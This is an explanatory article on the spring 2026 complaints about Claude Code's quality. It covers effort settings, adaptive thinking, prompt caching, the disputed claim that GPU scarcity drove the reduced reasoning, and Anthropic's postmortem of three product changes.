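# Compute scarcity and Claude Code's reduced reasoning effort in the spring 2026 quality dispute

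## How Claude Code reasons and what its settings control

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that calls one of the company's Claude models to read, edit and run code on a user's machine. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. They said it seemed less intelligent, forgot why it had started a change, repeated itself, and used up their allowance faster than they expected. In April, the news site IBTimes reported that Anthropic had quietly reduced Claude's thinking, and that experts linked this to a strained supply of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in running AI models. In its postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product and said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic did lower the default amount of reasoning in early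 March, so the two accounts agree on that point. It is still unclear whether the decision had anything to do with a shortage of compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run models.

### The path of a request

A language model on its own can only produce text. To fix a bug, it needs software that opens files, runs commands and keeps track of the conversation. Engineers call this software the harness, and Anthropic writes in the product's glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness also contains the default settings and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that precede every conversation.

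*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), an explainer by a member of the Claude Code team, describes what happens when a user types a message such as "fix the failing tests". The harness combines the message with the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the project's instruction file, the conversation so far and any files already in context. It sends all of this as a single request to the API, the interface that both Anthropic's and customers' programs use to call Claude models. The inference layer, which consists of the servers and software behind the API, runs the model and returns its output.

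The server splits the text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and converts each token to a number from a fixed vocabulary. The word *const*, common in JavaScript, might become 1978. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After *const x = await*, the token *fetch* is far more likely than *banana*. The server picks one of the most likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next one. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change with later requests. Hallie attributes most of the user's waiting time, and most of the cost of output, to this loop.

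Some of the model's output tokens are thinking, which is reasoning text generated before or between its visible answers and actions. Others form tool calls, which name a tool and what to do with it. The rest is text for the user. The harness carries out each tool call on the user's machine and sends the result back to the model in a new request. For the failing tests, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude running the test suite, reading the error output, searching for the relevant source files, reading them, editing them and running the tests again. One message from the user can set off dozens of such actions before Claude reports back.

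### Thinking, effort and adaptive thinking

The model generates thinking tokens in the same loop as the rest of its output, and each one costs the same. Thinking helps because, by the time the model writes the code, its earlier reasoning is part of the input, alongside the files it has read, and can influence each new token as they do. This helps a good deal with finding a subtle bug that has several possible causes, but hardly at all with renaming a variable. Each thinking token requires another pass through the weights, so more thinking means a longer wait, more tokens to pay for and more work for the servers.

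Anthropic states in the postmortem that longer thinking generally gives better output. But according to *What does Claude's effort setting control*, part of the company's training material, one symptom of too much effort is that a model reaches a correct answer, keeps verifying it and talks itself out of it. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, under a post by bcherny (Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team), proposed a simple reason. If each token has a probability *p* of being a wrong step, the chance of at least one wrong step in *N* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a thousand, a thousand tokens of thinking have a 63% chance of including a wrong step. The formula is too pessimistic as a model of the whole process because, as another commenter answered, the model can recover from a wrong step, but it does explain why extra reasoning carries a risk as well as a cost.

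The effort level guides how much Claude reasons and writes. It has five values (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), though not every model offers them all. The harness sends the chosen level along with the prompt, and the model has been trained to behave differently at each level. According to *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's current developer documentation, Claude minimises thinking at low and skips it on simple tasks. At medium it thinks moderately and may still skip thinking on simple queries. At high it thinks on most requests that would benefit. It thinks more deeply at xhigh and max, with no constraint on length at max.

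Anthropic's *Effort* describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting applies to every output token, including thinking and tool calls. At lower effort, Claude reads fewer files, checks its work less, and is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to spend tokens finding it. In Hallie's example, the same prompt generates roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level. Hallie also offers a rule of thumb for telling a lack of effort from a lack of ability. If Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway through a job, the user should raise the effort. If it had all the context, clearly tried and still failed, the user needs a larger model. By that rule, a lower default would produce the kind of carelessness that can make a capable model look like a worse one.

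Effort matters so much because of a change in how Claude models allot their thinking. Earlier models work with a fixed budget. The developer has to set the maximum number of tokens the model may use for reasoning, according to *Extended thinking*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude. With adaptive thinking, the model instead decides at each step whether to reason and for how long. This became the default in Claude Code with the release of Opus 4.6 on 9 February 2026, according to bcherny, who wrote that it tends to work better than fixed budgets across the board. Users of Opus 4.6 could switch back to a fixed budget, but the model then cannot reason between tool calls, according to Anthropic's own *Extended thinking* guide.

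This makes a fall in thinking hard to interpret. Under adaptive thinking, the amount depends on the task, and Anthropic says thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation grows longer. A user whose sessions became longer in March could have seen less thinking per request without any change in settings. Most users also can't check the reasoning directly, because Claude Code hides the full text by default, although users pay for all of it. Developers who call the API directly get a count of thinking tokens. In the sample response in Anthropic's documentation, thinking accounts for 312 of 348 output tokens.

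### How the settings have changed since

Today's documentation is useful for understanding how these controls work but unreliable for their values in the spring. The current values below come from Anthropic's *Model configuration* as it stood in November 2026.

| Setting in Claude Code | Spring 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default effort | Opus 4.6: high in February, medium from early March, high again from 7 April. Opus 4.7: xhigh | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5: medium. Opus 4.7: xhigh. Other models with effort levels: high |
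| Levels on offer | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6: all but xhigh | All five on the newer models |
| Fixed thinking budget | An option on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Still an option on those two, but on no later model |
| Turning thinking off | Possible | Impossible on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models |

Anthropic calibrates the effort scale separately for each model, so the same level means different amounts of work on different models. In the table, Opus 5.5, the standard model for subscribers, now starts at medium, but this is not a return to the setting Anthropic abandoned in April. In the company's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matches or exceeds its predecessor, Opus 5, at high on coding and knowledge work, and it tends to think more per turn at any given level. In the spring, bcherny gave the new default as "Medium effort (85)", which includes the number behind the label.

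The default effort level also depends on where a request comes from. Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high through the API, according to Anthropic's guide to effort, and to medium in Claude Code. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but Claude Code sends a different effort value.

### The prompt cache

A Claude model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to re-send the whole conversation each time: the system prompt, every earlier message, every file Claude has read and every tool result. In a long session, this can come to hundreds of thousands of tokens, nearly all identical to those in the previous request.

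The prompt cache stores the processing of that earlier text so that the servers don't have to repeat it. It matches the beginning of a request, the prefix, against what the servers processed recently. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* stresses that the match must be exact, so a change anywhere in the prefix forces the servers to recompute everything after it. A change near the end of the conversation therefore requires little recomputation, but a change to the system prompt, which comes first, makes the servers recompute everything.

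Changing the effort level also prevents reuse of the cache on most models, because the level is part of the prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* demonstrates this with a script that sends three requests about one long passage. The first request stored 3,546 tokens in the cache, and the second read all of them back. The third lowered the effort from medium to low and read nothing from the cache, so the servers had to process and store the same tokens again.

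Reading a token from the cache costs roughly a tenth of the ordinary input price. Writing one to a cache that lasts an hour costs twice the ordinary price, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. If a long session misses the one-hour cache and has to write its history there again, processing that history therefore costs about twenty times as much as it would with a cache hit. The user also waits longer for the answer to start.

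Cache entries expire when they go unused. Under the current rules, a subscriber's main conversation stays in the cache for an hour after the last request. For customers who pay by the token, the limit is five minutes unless they choose otherwise. Anyone who returns to a large session after more than an hour therefore starts with a cache miss. One of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem concerned these idle sessions.

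### Subscribers and customers who pay per token

Only some customers see those twenty-fold differences on their bills. Companies and developers who use an API key pay for each token. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Thinking counts as output, so 10,000 tokens of it cost 40 cents. When these customers want Claude to reason for longer, Anthropic's costs and revenue both rise.

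Subscribers to the Pro and Max plans instead pay a flat fee and have usage limits, which cap how much they can use in a five-hour or weekly period. Anthropic marketed Max as offering "5x or 20x more usage", and *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US judge has let key claims over that marketing proceed. Subscribers who reach the cap can buy usage credits, and then they too pay for what they use. Below the cap, an extra 10,000 tokens of thinking bring Anthropic no revenue but use up some of the subscriber's allowance and some of the company's compute.

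A lower default effort therefore gives subscribers more requests from the same plan and lets Anthropic serve more subscribers with the same chips. Either benefit would be a reason to choose it, so Anthropic's motive cannot be inferred from the setting alone.

### What "Claude got worse" can mean

Claude can get worse for quite different reasons, and a user sees only the result. The weights might have changed. Weights stay fixed once training ends, so this would mean that Anthropic had put a different model behind the same name. Everyone who called that name would then get the new model, whatever software they used.

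Alternatively, the serving might have changed. The same weights can produce worse output if, for example, a server is faulty or the inference layer does the arithmetic at lower precision to save compute. This would also affect customers who call the API directly, at least those whose requests reached the affected machines.

Another possibility is that only the product settings changed, in the harness. A new line in the system prompt, a rule that drops old reasoning from the history, or a lower default effort changes what the model receives without changing the model or the servers. Customers calling the same model from their own software, with their own settings, would notice no difference. Anthropic reported that all three of its changes were of this kind and that the API and the inference layer were unaffected.

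The default effort level fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because the harness sets it but its effect occurs on the servers, where lower effort means fewer passes through the weights for each task. When a user's default went from high to medium in March, the same model on the same machines did less work. Users who knew about the change could undo it with a single command. Anthropic had explained it in a dialog inside the product, but one commenter beneath bcherny's post did not realise that the default was now medium until the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

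## The claim that scarce GPUs led Anthropic to cut Claude's thinking

By April 2026, users had been complaining about Claude Code on GitHub, Reddit and X for weeks, and the general press began to cover the dispute. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* continues "Experts Say AI Demand Starting to Strain GPU Supply", which suggests that scarce GPUs led to the reduction. In the text, IBTimes UK was more cautious about this link, writing only that "some believe performance may have been adjusted" to keep systems stable under heavy load.

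The article includes two X posts from 12 April but doesn't mention Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, so IBTimes UK almost certainly published it between those dates.

### Teng Yan's two posts

The only source IBTimes UK names for the reduction in thinking is Teng Yan, who wrote both posts. Readers could easily miss this because IBTimes UK introduces the first post as part of a widely shared thread by "users", and the second as a thread in which "more users shared similar experiences". In the second post, Yan offers a theory about why Anthropic would have made the change but describes no experience with Claude.

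Yan is a former doctor who now writes about technology and runs Chain of Thought Research, a newsletter with more than 10,000 subscribers, according to the author's note in Reletter's *Teng's Thoughts*. That directory page is for an earlier newsletter, whose issues covered cryptocurrency and its overlap with AI. Yan also produces a five-minute news podcast, *The COT Daily AI Brief* (2025). Yan's background is in market commentary, and Yan did not claim any inside knowledge of Anthropic in the posts.

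In the first post, Yan wrote that Anthropic had "sneakily turned down how hard claude thinks before editing code". Yan said the company had changed the default from high to medium effort and hidden the reasoning from session logs, without telling users about either change. As evidence, Yan cited the logs of about 7,000 sessions that a director at the chipmaker AMD had analysed.

Anthropic did change the default effort level. It had also hidden Claude's reasoning from view, although Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, maintained that this affected only the display and not the thinking. Yan was wrong that Anthropic gave no notice, at least for the default. VentureBeat reported that Cherny answered the accusation of secrecy with "This is false" and pointed to the product's changelog and to a dialog that users saw on opening Claude Code. On 6 March he had posted on X that users could change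 the level at any time.

So "without user notice" is false, but "quietly" has some basis. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article of 14 April, also says Anthropic "quietly made" the changes, while noting the changelog entry. Many users told the company that it had not drawn enough attention to the new default. Even if they knew about it, Pro subscribers could not change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

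IBTimes UK also left out that Anthropic had already begun to reverse the change. On 7 April, five days before Yan's posts, the company moved the default back to high for customers using API keys or other companies' cloud platforms and for those on Team and Enterprise plans, according to the changelog entry VentureBeat cites. Anyone reading the article in mid-April would have thought the lower default still applied to everyone.

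IBTimes UK reported that Claude's answers felt slower as well as less sharp, but lower effort should make answers arrive sooner. Overloaded servers could slow them down, and so could repeated prompt cache misses, which Anthropic later traced to a bug it had introduced on 26 March. The complaints that IBTimes UK attributed to one cause therefore probably had several.

### The step from scarcity to rationing

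Yan made the argument about GPUs in a second post. Yan did not blame Anthropic, because "compute is v tight", and reasoned that "user base exploding fixed infra = less per session" and that the company would "have to ration somewhere".

The arithmetic is sound. If a fixed amount of compute *C* serves *n* sessions, each session gets an average of *C*/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. But the formula doesn't determine how a company will respond. Anthropic could let each subscriber send fewer requests, make everyone wait longer, turn new customers away, move chips from research to serving, or have Claude reason less. It had openly chosen to limit requests. On 26 March, Thariq Shihipar of its technical staff announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, "to manage growing demand for Claude". That announcement supports Yan's premise that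 Anthropic had to ration. But it also shows that Anthropic was already rationing in a way unrelated to effort, so the need to ration is not evidence that the default effort level was part of the rationing. *C* was also not fixed, since Anthropic was adding capacity, though perhaps not as fast as it was adding users.

Yan's evidence for the shortage was "our CRS index", which supposedly put GPUs in "scarcity territory". Neither Yan's post nor the article explains what the letters stand for, what data go into the index (which could be rental prices, waiting times or something else), or how high it must be before GPUs count as scarce. Chain of Thought does not appear to have published a method. Yan presented the index as a measure of GPUs in general, so it cannot show how busy Anthropic's own servers were.

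SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* supports the broader point about supply independently of Yan's index. It introduced an index of the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip for a year and reported a 40% rise, with demand for Claude among the causes.

IBTimes UK did not cite this index, and Yan is the only person it named on either the GPU shortage or Claude's effort settings. It attributed the rest to anonymous "experts", although specialists were willing to speak publicly at the time. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team building Nvidia's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that "we're all supply constrained" and that securing compute for his teams had become one of his main jobs. If Nvidia's own researchers could not get all the chips they wanted, the second half of the IBTimes headline was surely right, but Catanzaro was not talking about Claude's effort settings.

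More than half of the article is about a different, more capable model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected organisations. IBTimes UK noted that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, had warned bank leaders about Mythos. It drew its own link between that warning and unannounced changes in Claude, citing the danger of AI tools that "change without notice". According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), the officials called the bank leaders to a meeting about cyber risk so that banks would take precautions to defend their systems.

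The article contains no reply from Anthropic, although on 11 April, the day before Yan's posts, Shihipar had written on X that the company does not "degrade" its models to better serve demand.

### Three versions of the claim

People who said that scarce GPUs had cut Claude's thinking meant at least three different things, which require different evidence.

The most serious version of the claim is that Anthropic secretly reduced Claude's reasoning whenever its servers were busy. IBTimes UK came close to saying this when it mentioned heavy load, and VentureBeat reported that users were making the accusation outright, but called it unproven. If it were true, Claude would have reasoned less as demand rose. Reasoning should have been lowest on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, the hours for which Anthropic tightened its session limits, and should have recovered at night. Choosing a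 higher effort level would not fully protect a user, because the cut would happen on the servers after the request arrived. Customers who called the API from their own software would probably notice it too.

In a post that Nolan quoted on 14 April, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, described two weeks of frustrating sessions and wrote, "I set effort to max, yet it's extremely sloppy". A lower default can't explain that, since he had overridden it. Throttling might, but so might the bug of 26 March, which made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning during a session until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The bug could have made Claude forgetful and repetitive at any effort level, and it was live for much of the period he was probably describing.

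A second version of the claim is that Anthropic lowered the default effort level for everyone to save capacity, regardless of the time of day. Reasoning would then fall once, in early March, and stay down at all hours for anyone who left the setting alone. Users could restore it with one command, and developers who set their own effort level through the API would see no change. But a lower default would produce this pattern whatever the reason for it, so users could tell from their logs that Claude reasoned less from a certain date, but not why Anthropic had made the decision. Establishing the reason would take evidence about the decision itself, such as an internal document or testimony from someone involved. Without that, it would help to know whether the default moved with the supply of chips.

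In the mildest version of the claim, scarcity was one pressure among several. Anthropic may have wanted shorter waits and lower token use, as it said, while a shortage of chips made both more urgent. The pattern in the logs would again be the same. With plenty of GPUs, Anthropic would have left the default at high if its purpose was to save capacity, but it might have lowered the default anyway, perhaps later or after more testing, if scarcity was only a contributing pressure. Before any evidence is considered, this version is the most plausible of the three, partly because it is the weakest claim. It would still be wrong if the people who chose medium effort gave no weight to capacity and the long waits came entirely from the length of Claude's thinking, not from crowded servers.

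### The case for a capacity motive

In *The Pulse*, part of his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely Orosz made the fullest argument that Anthropic was saving compute. On 7 May, two weeks after the postmortem, he asked whether capacity problems had "led Anthropic to make Claude worse". He noted that the company had struggled with capacity for months and that, "conveniently", the weaker Claude Code had reduced the load on its servers. Anthropic had taken other unpopular steps that would also have reduced the load. It had removed Claude Code from some customers' $20 plans, including that of one developer who had subscribed a few days earlier, and had banned some corporate accounts without warning. Each of these changes might have had its own explanation, but Orosz thought that together they looked like cutbacks by a company that could not serve its existing customers. He also quoted Anthropic's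 chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said the day before that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold.

Orosz then pointed to Anthropic's new agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI. Alongside the deal, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Because Anthropic loosened these restrictions as soon as it secured more capacity, it is reasonable to conclude that it had imposed them for lack of capacity.

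That reasoning explains the usage limits well but the effort level poorly. Anthropic began moving the default back to high on 7 April, a month before it announced the Colossus deal, and in late April it was still telling Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. If it had lowered the default mainly to save compute, it gave up that saving while it still needed it. Paying customers' anger may by then have become a bigger problem than the compute shortage, but in that case the reversal is evidence of a backlash, and the original motive is still uncertain. Orosz raised the explanation as a question.

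*Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, makes a version of the milder claim. It repeats without dispute Anthropic's explanation that high effort had caused some users extreme delays, but adds that the motivation for such changes "increasingly ties back to an industry-wide compute crunch". Its evidence is circumstantial: interruptions to Anthropic's API, rising GPU prices, OpenAI's decision to close its video app Sora, and GitHub's pause on new sign-ups for some of its Copilot plans. An earlier Decoder article, *The AI industry is running out of compute*, had presented much of the same evidence, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. This evidence shows that AI companies were making decisions under pressure from scarce compute, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's product team could ignore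 the subject, but it doesn't show what the team discussed in early March.

The two sides differ over why Anthropic wanted Claude to use fewer tokens. In an article of 14 April, Nolan wrote that Anthropic had lowered the effort level "to economize on the number of tokens", then discussed the company's supply of compute. Cherny said that users had complained of Claude consuming too many tokens. These accounts can both be true, since using fewer tokens benefits both subscribers and Anthropic. Nolan reported only "widespread speculation" about a shortage. Some of it came from Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI's revenue chief in an internal memo, and they had an interest in customers believing it.

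*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), published the day after the postmortem, predicted that the speculation would grow. In a statement for the article, Anthropic acknowledged the strain on its compute, "particularly at peak hours", and called compute a constraint on the whole industry, but it attributed the problems in Claude Code to "specific technical causes" instead. Anthropic thus confirmed the shortage that critics had alleged, but not that it caused the decline in quality.

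### The theory that Mythos took the compute

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, published on 16 April, reports speculation by some users that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to save money, or to free chips for Mythos and other advanced work. The theory has some technical basis, since a company can use many of the same chips to train a new model or serve an existing one, and Mythos, which is larger than the Opus models, costs more to run. Nolan reported a related suspicion that Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it lacked the capacity for a broad release. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and told Axios that neither Mythos nor compute constraints had anything to do with the change in default effort.

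The timing offers the theory only limited support. Anthropic announced Mythos the same week in April that it began restoring high effort. If it had been diverting compute from Claude Code users to serve Mythos, their default should have stayed low or dropped further once selected customers began using the new model. The dates would fit better if Anthropic had diverted chips to train or test Mythos, since those chips might have become free around the announcement. But no one who advanced the theory had figures for how Anthropic divided its chips between training and serving, and the coincidence of dates is weak evidence because Anthropic was changing its products every few weeks.

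Axios also mentions that people grow used to a tool that at first seemed magical and then begin to notice its mistakes, even if Claude itself hasn't changed. This may well explain some of the complaints, particularly the vaguer ones. It cannot explain the lower default reasoning effort, which Anthropic had confirmed by the time Axios wrote.

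## Anthropic's account: three product changes and a denial

Anthropic published nothing substantial under its own name until its postmortem of 23 April. Before then, two employees, Boris Cherny and Thariq Shihipar, gave most of its side of the dispute in replies to users on GitHub, Hacker News and X. In the postmortem, the company changed its reasons for lowering the default effort slightly and admitted much more.

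### Replies and denials before the postmortem

Anthropic gave its first reason in the release note of 4 March, which described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" (copy sent out by NewReleases, a notification service for developers, as *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*).

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director whose logs Yan later cited, complained on GitHub that Claude's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. Cherny replied about four days later and copied his reply to Hacker News as bcherny. He thought Laurenzo's analysis had probably treated thinking as missing when it was only hidden, since the transcripts on a user's machine no longer contained the reasoning text. He also said that two February changes could have affected the thinking itself. One was the move to adaptive thinking on 9 February, and the other was the switch to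 medium effort by default, which he dated to 3 March (Anthropic's postmortem and changelog both give 4 March). The switch to medium effort therefore came too late to explain the drop Laurenzo reported in February.

Cherny wrote that medium effort was "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve for most users". Latency is the time a user waits for a response. He didn't specify whether "cost" meant the customer's or Anthropic's. He added that ideally the company would have launched Opus 4.6 at medium, which would make February's high default the mistake.

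Some five hours later Cherny, again posting as bcherny, responded to a user who had reported sessions in which Claude invented facts, including a version number for Stripe's payment API and a list of software packages. After reading five transcripts, he confirmed that every request had been sent at high effort, so the lower default was not to blame. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, and had been right on the turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning, and suggested a fixed budget as a temporary workaround. One reader who tried this reported a huge difference, while another soon got similarly poor results. Anthropic does not mention adaptive thinking in the postmortem.

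In a post on 11 April, Shihipar denied that Anthropic degrades its models to better serve demand. According to VentureBeat, Shihipar also said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about falling quality. A day earlier, Anthropic had shipped the fix for a bug that made Claude forgetful. Shihipar may have been addressing only the accusation of deliberate degradation, but nothing in VentureBeat's report suggests that the post mentioned the bug.

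At about the same time, Cherny replied "This is false" to the charge from Yan and others that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. He now gave users' complaints about token use as the reason, and VentureBeat's account of his reply does not mention delay. When Nolan asked Anthropic specific questions about the complaints for Fortune's 14 April article, the company declined to answer on the record.

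Anthropic said more to Axios two days later, denying that the effort setting had any link to compute or Mythos. Shihipar had spoken about Anthropic's models in general. The new denial contradicts the theory in the IBTimes headline. Anthropic also referred Axios to Cherny's X post of 6 March, which described low effort as faster and high effort as giving "more intelligence".

In the postmortem, Anthropic again gave delay as its first reason for lowering the default effort level. It said some users had been waiting so long that the interface seemed frozen. Its second reason was token use. Anthropic now called medium effort "the wrong tradeoff". It also issued its broadest denial yet, "We never intentionally degrade our models", but that covers the lowered default only if a default setting counts as part of a model.

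These reasons are compatible, but the most concrete one, the frozen interface, appears in neither the release note nor Cherny's long reply to Laurenzo. Anthropic's tone changed more than its reasons did. In the Fortune article of 24 April, Nolan wrote that Anthropic had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said that some changes were for users' benefit, and finally admitted to missteps. This is a little unfair to Cherny, who acknowledged the lower default in his first reply and a possible fault in adaptive thinking the same day. But he still defended medium as the right default for most people, one day before Anthropic began to abandon it.

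### The lower default effort

In February, when Opus 4.6 still ran at high effort by default, some users reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared to hang, and that it used a disproportionate number of tokens. Anthropic tested the effort levels and found that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let subscribers do more before they reached their limits. On 4 March, the company changed the default to medium for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

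The lower effort setting applied to every request, although the long waits were only occasional. Showing people that Claude was still working would have been a narrower remedy. Anthropic's changelog records several such changes in April, including hints that appear sooner during long operations (14 April) and a progress indicator with messages such as "almost done thinking" (20 April). By then the company had started to restore high effort.

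Soon after the March change, users began to say that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the effort setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a selector, but most people stayed on medium. It reversed the change to the default on 7 April, though Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) records that Pro and Max subscribers using the 4.6 models had to wait until the week of the postmortem.

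### The caching change and its bug

On 26 March Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumes sessions left idle for more than an hour, by which time the prompt cache has expired. The Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB, who often leaves sessions for hours or days and expects to resume them "with full context and power", wrote that the change made no sense.

Cherny replied that if a session has grown to 900,000 tokens and the user leaves it for an hour, the next message, however short, causes the servers to write more than 900,000 tokens to the cache at once. That uses up a significant share of the user's limits, especially on the Pro plan. His team had tried giving advice on X and adding a tip in the product to clear old conversations. It had then experimented with leaving out parts of the history, such as old tool results, messages or thinking, and found that leaving out the thinking worked best.

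Claude Code was supposed to do this once per break. On the first request afterward, it would ask the API to drop all but the latest block of thinking, leaving the servers less text to process. Claude's new reasoning would then build up in the history as usual. Because of the bug, Claude Code kept sending that instruction with every request until the user closed the program.

Suppose someone is working on an online shop's checkout page and, for simplicity, that Claude reasons once per turn.

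| Turn | User's request | Claude's new thinking | Earlier thinking Claude can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fix the wrong totals | A: round the tax on each item, because the accounting software does | None |
| 2 | Add tests | B: test baskets with many cheap items | A |
| | *Break of 90 minutes* | | |
| 3 | Add discount codes | C: take discounts off before tax, or the receipts will be wrong | B |
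| 4 | Add refunds | D: reuse the tax stored with the order | C |
| 5 | Simplify the calculation | E | D |

On turn 5, Claude still has the code, the user's messages, its own replies and the tool results, but it can no longer see why it took discounts off before tax. The order of the steps may now look arbitrary, and Claude could easily change it when asked to simplify the code. If the clearing had happened only once, as planned, Claude would still have had at least B, C and D. It would still have lost A on turn 3, which is what 6keZbCECT2uB objected to.

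Sending a message during a tool call made the problem worse. The message started a new turn, so the API dropped even the reasoning behind the work in progress. Anthropic writes that Claude would carry on "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its course. Users experienced this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Each time the API dropped another block of thinking, the rest of the request no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses made some users reach their limits sooner than they expected. If the company had made the change to save compute, the bug would have undone some of that saving. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April, after the bug had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for fifteen days.

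Anthropic's reasons vary here too. Its summary of the change mentions latency, its detailed explanation mentions the user's cost of resuming, and Cherny emphasised usage limits. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suspected that latency was "a convenient excuse" for cutting the company's own costs. Dropping old thinking would reduce latency, usage, and costs for both users and Anthropic, so the commenter could be right that it saved the company money but wrong that this was the motive.

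Another reader, replying to Cherny, would have preferred a choice, with a message stating what share of the five-hour limit resuming with everything intact would use and how much the user could save by dropping old thinking. Anthropic has since added part of this. According to the changelog, since 22 April the command for resuming a session has offered to summarise large, old sessions before Claude reads them again.

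Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but some people routinely work in them. In a note on Anthropic's postmortem, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that he had 11 open on his computer after closing dozens more. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in idle sessions than in recent ones.

### The word limits

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length. According to Anthropic, this makes it smarter on hard problems, but it also produces more output tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, the company tried to shorten its output in several ways, including a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task required more detail. The instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

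The instruction limited visible text and did not mention thinking. But text between tool calls can guide Claude's later output just as thinking does, for example when Claude notes that a test is failing because a configuration file is missing. A 25-word limit leaves room for little more than announcing the next step. Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits made Claude's output worse, but its remark that Opus 4.7 is smarter when it is verbose fits this explanation.

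While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, and because it writes that the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The limits can account for only four days of complaints.

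InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which differ from the two numerical limits, so Anthropic may have removed the limits as it said but left in other wording with a similar effect.

### Why testing missed the faults

Only the repeated clearing of Claude's thinking was strictly a bug, in that the software did something its programmers had not intended. Anthropic chose the lower default reasoning effort and the word limits deliberately, and both worked as designed, but it misjudged how they would affect the quality of Claude's work.

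Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence on most tasks, and the company had decided to accept that. The finding does not rule out a large loss on the hardest tasks, which were the ones Laurenzo was complaining about. Several weeks of internal testing of the word limits showed no loss, because the evaluations Anthropic was running did not include the one that later revealed the drop.

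The clearing bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of Claude Code. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran on Anthropic's servers and affected only its staff. The other changed how Claude Code displays thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested builds meant for the public. If it did the same for customers, most people who used Claude Code in a terminal would not have encountered the bug. Anthropic does not say how many sessions the bug affected.

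Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards it ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6, the newest Opus model at the time Anthropic shipped the change.

The overlapping changes made diagnosis harder still. In early April a Max subscriber could have had both medium effort and the clearing bug. An Enterprise customer might have got high effort back on 7 April but kept the bug for three more days. Someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until the word limits took effect on 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

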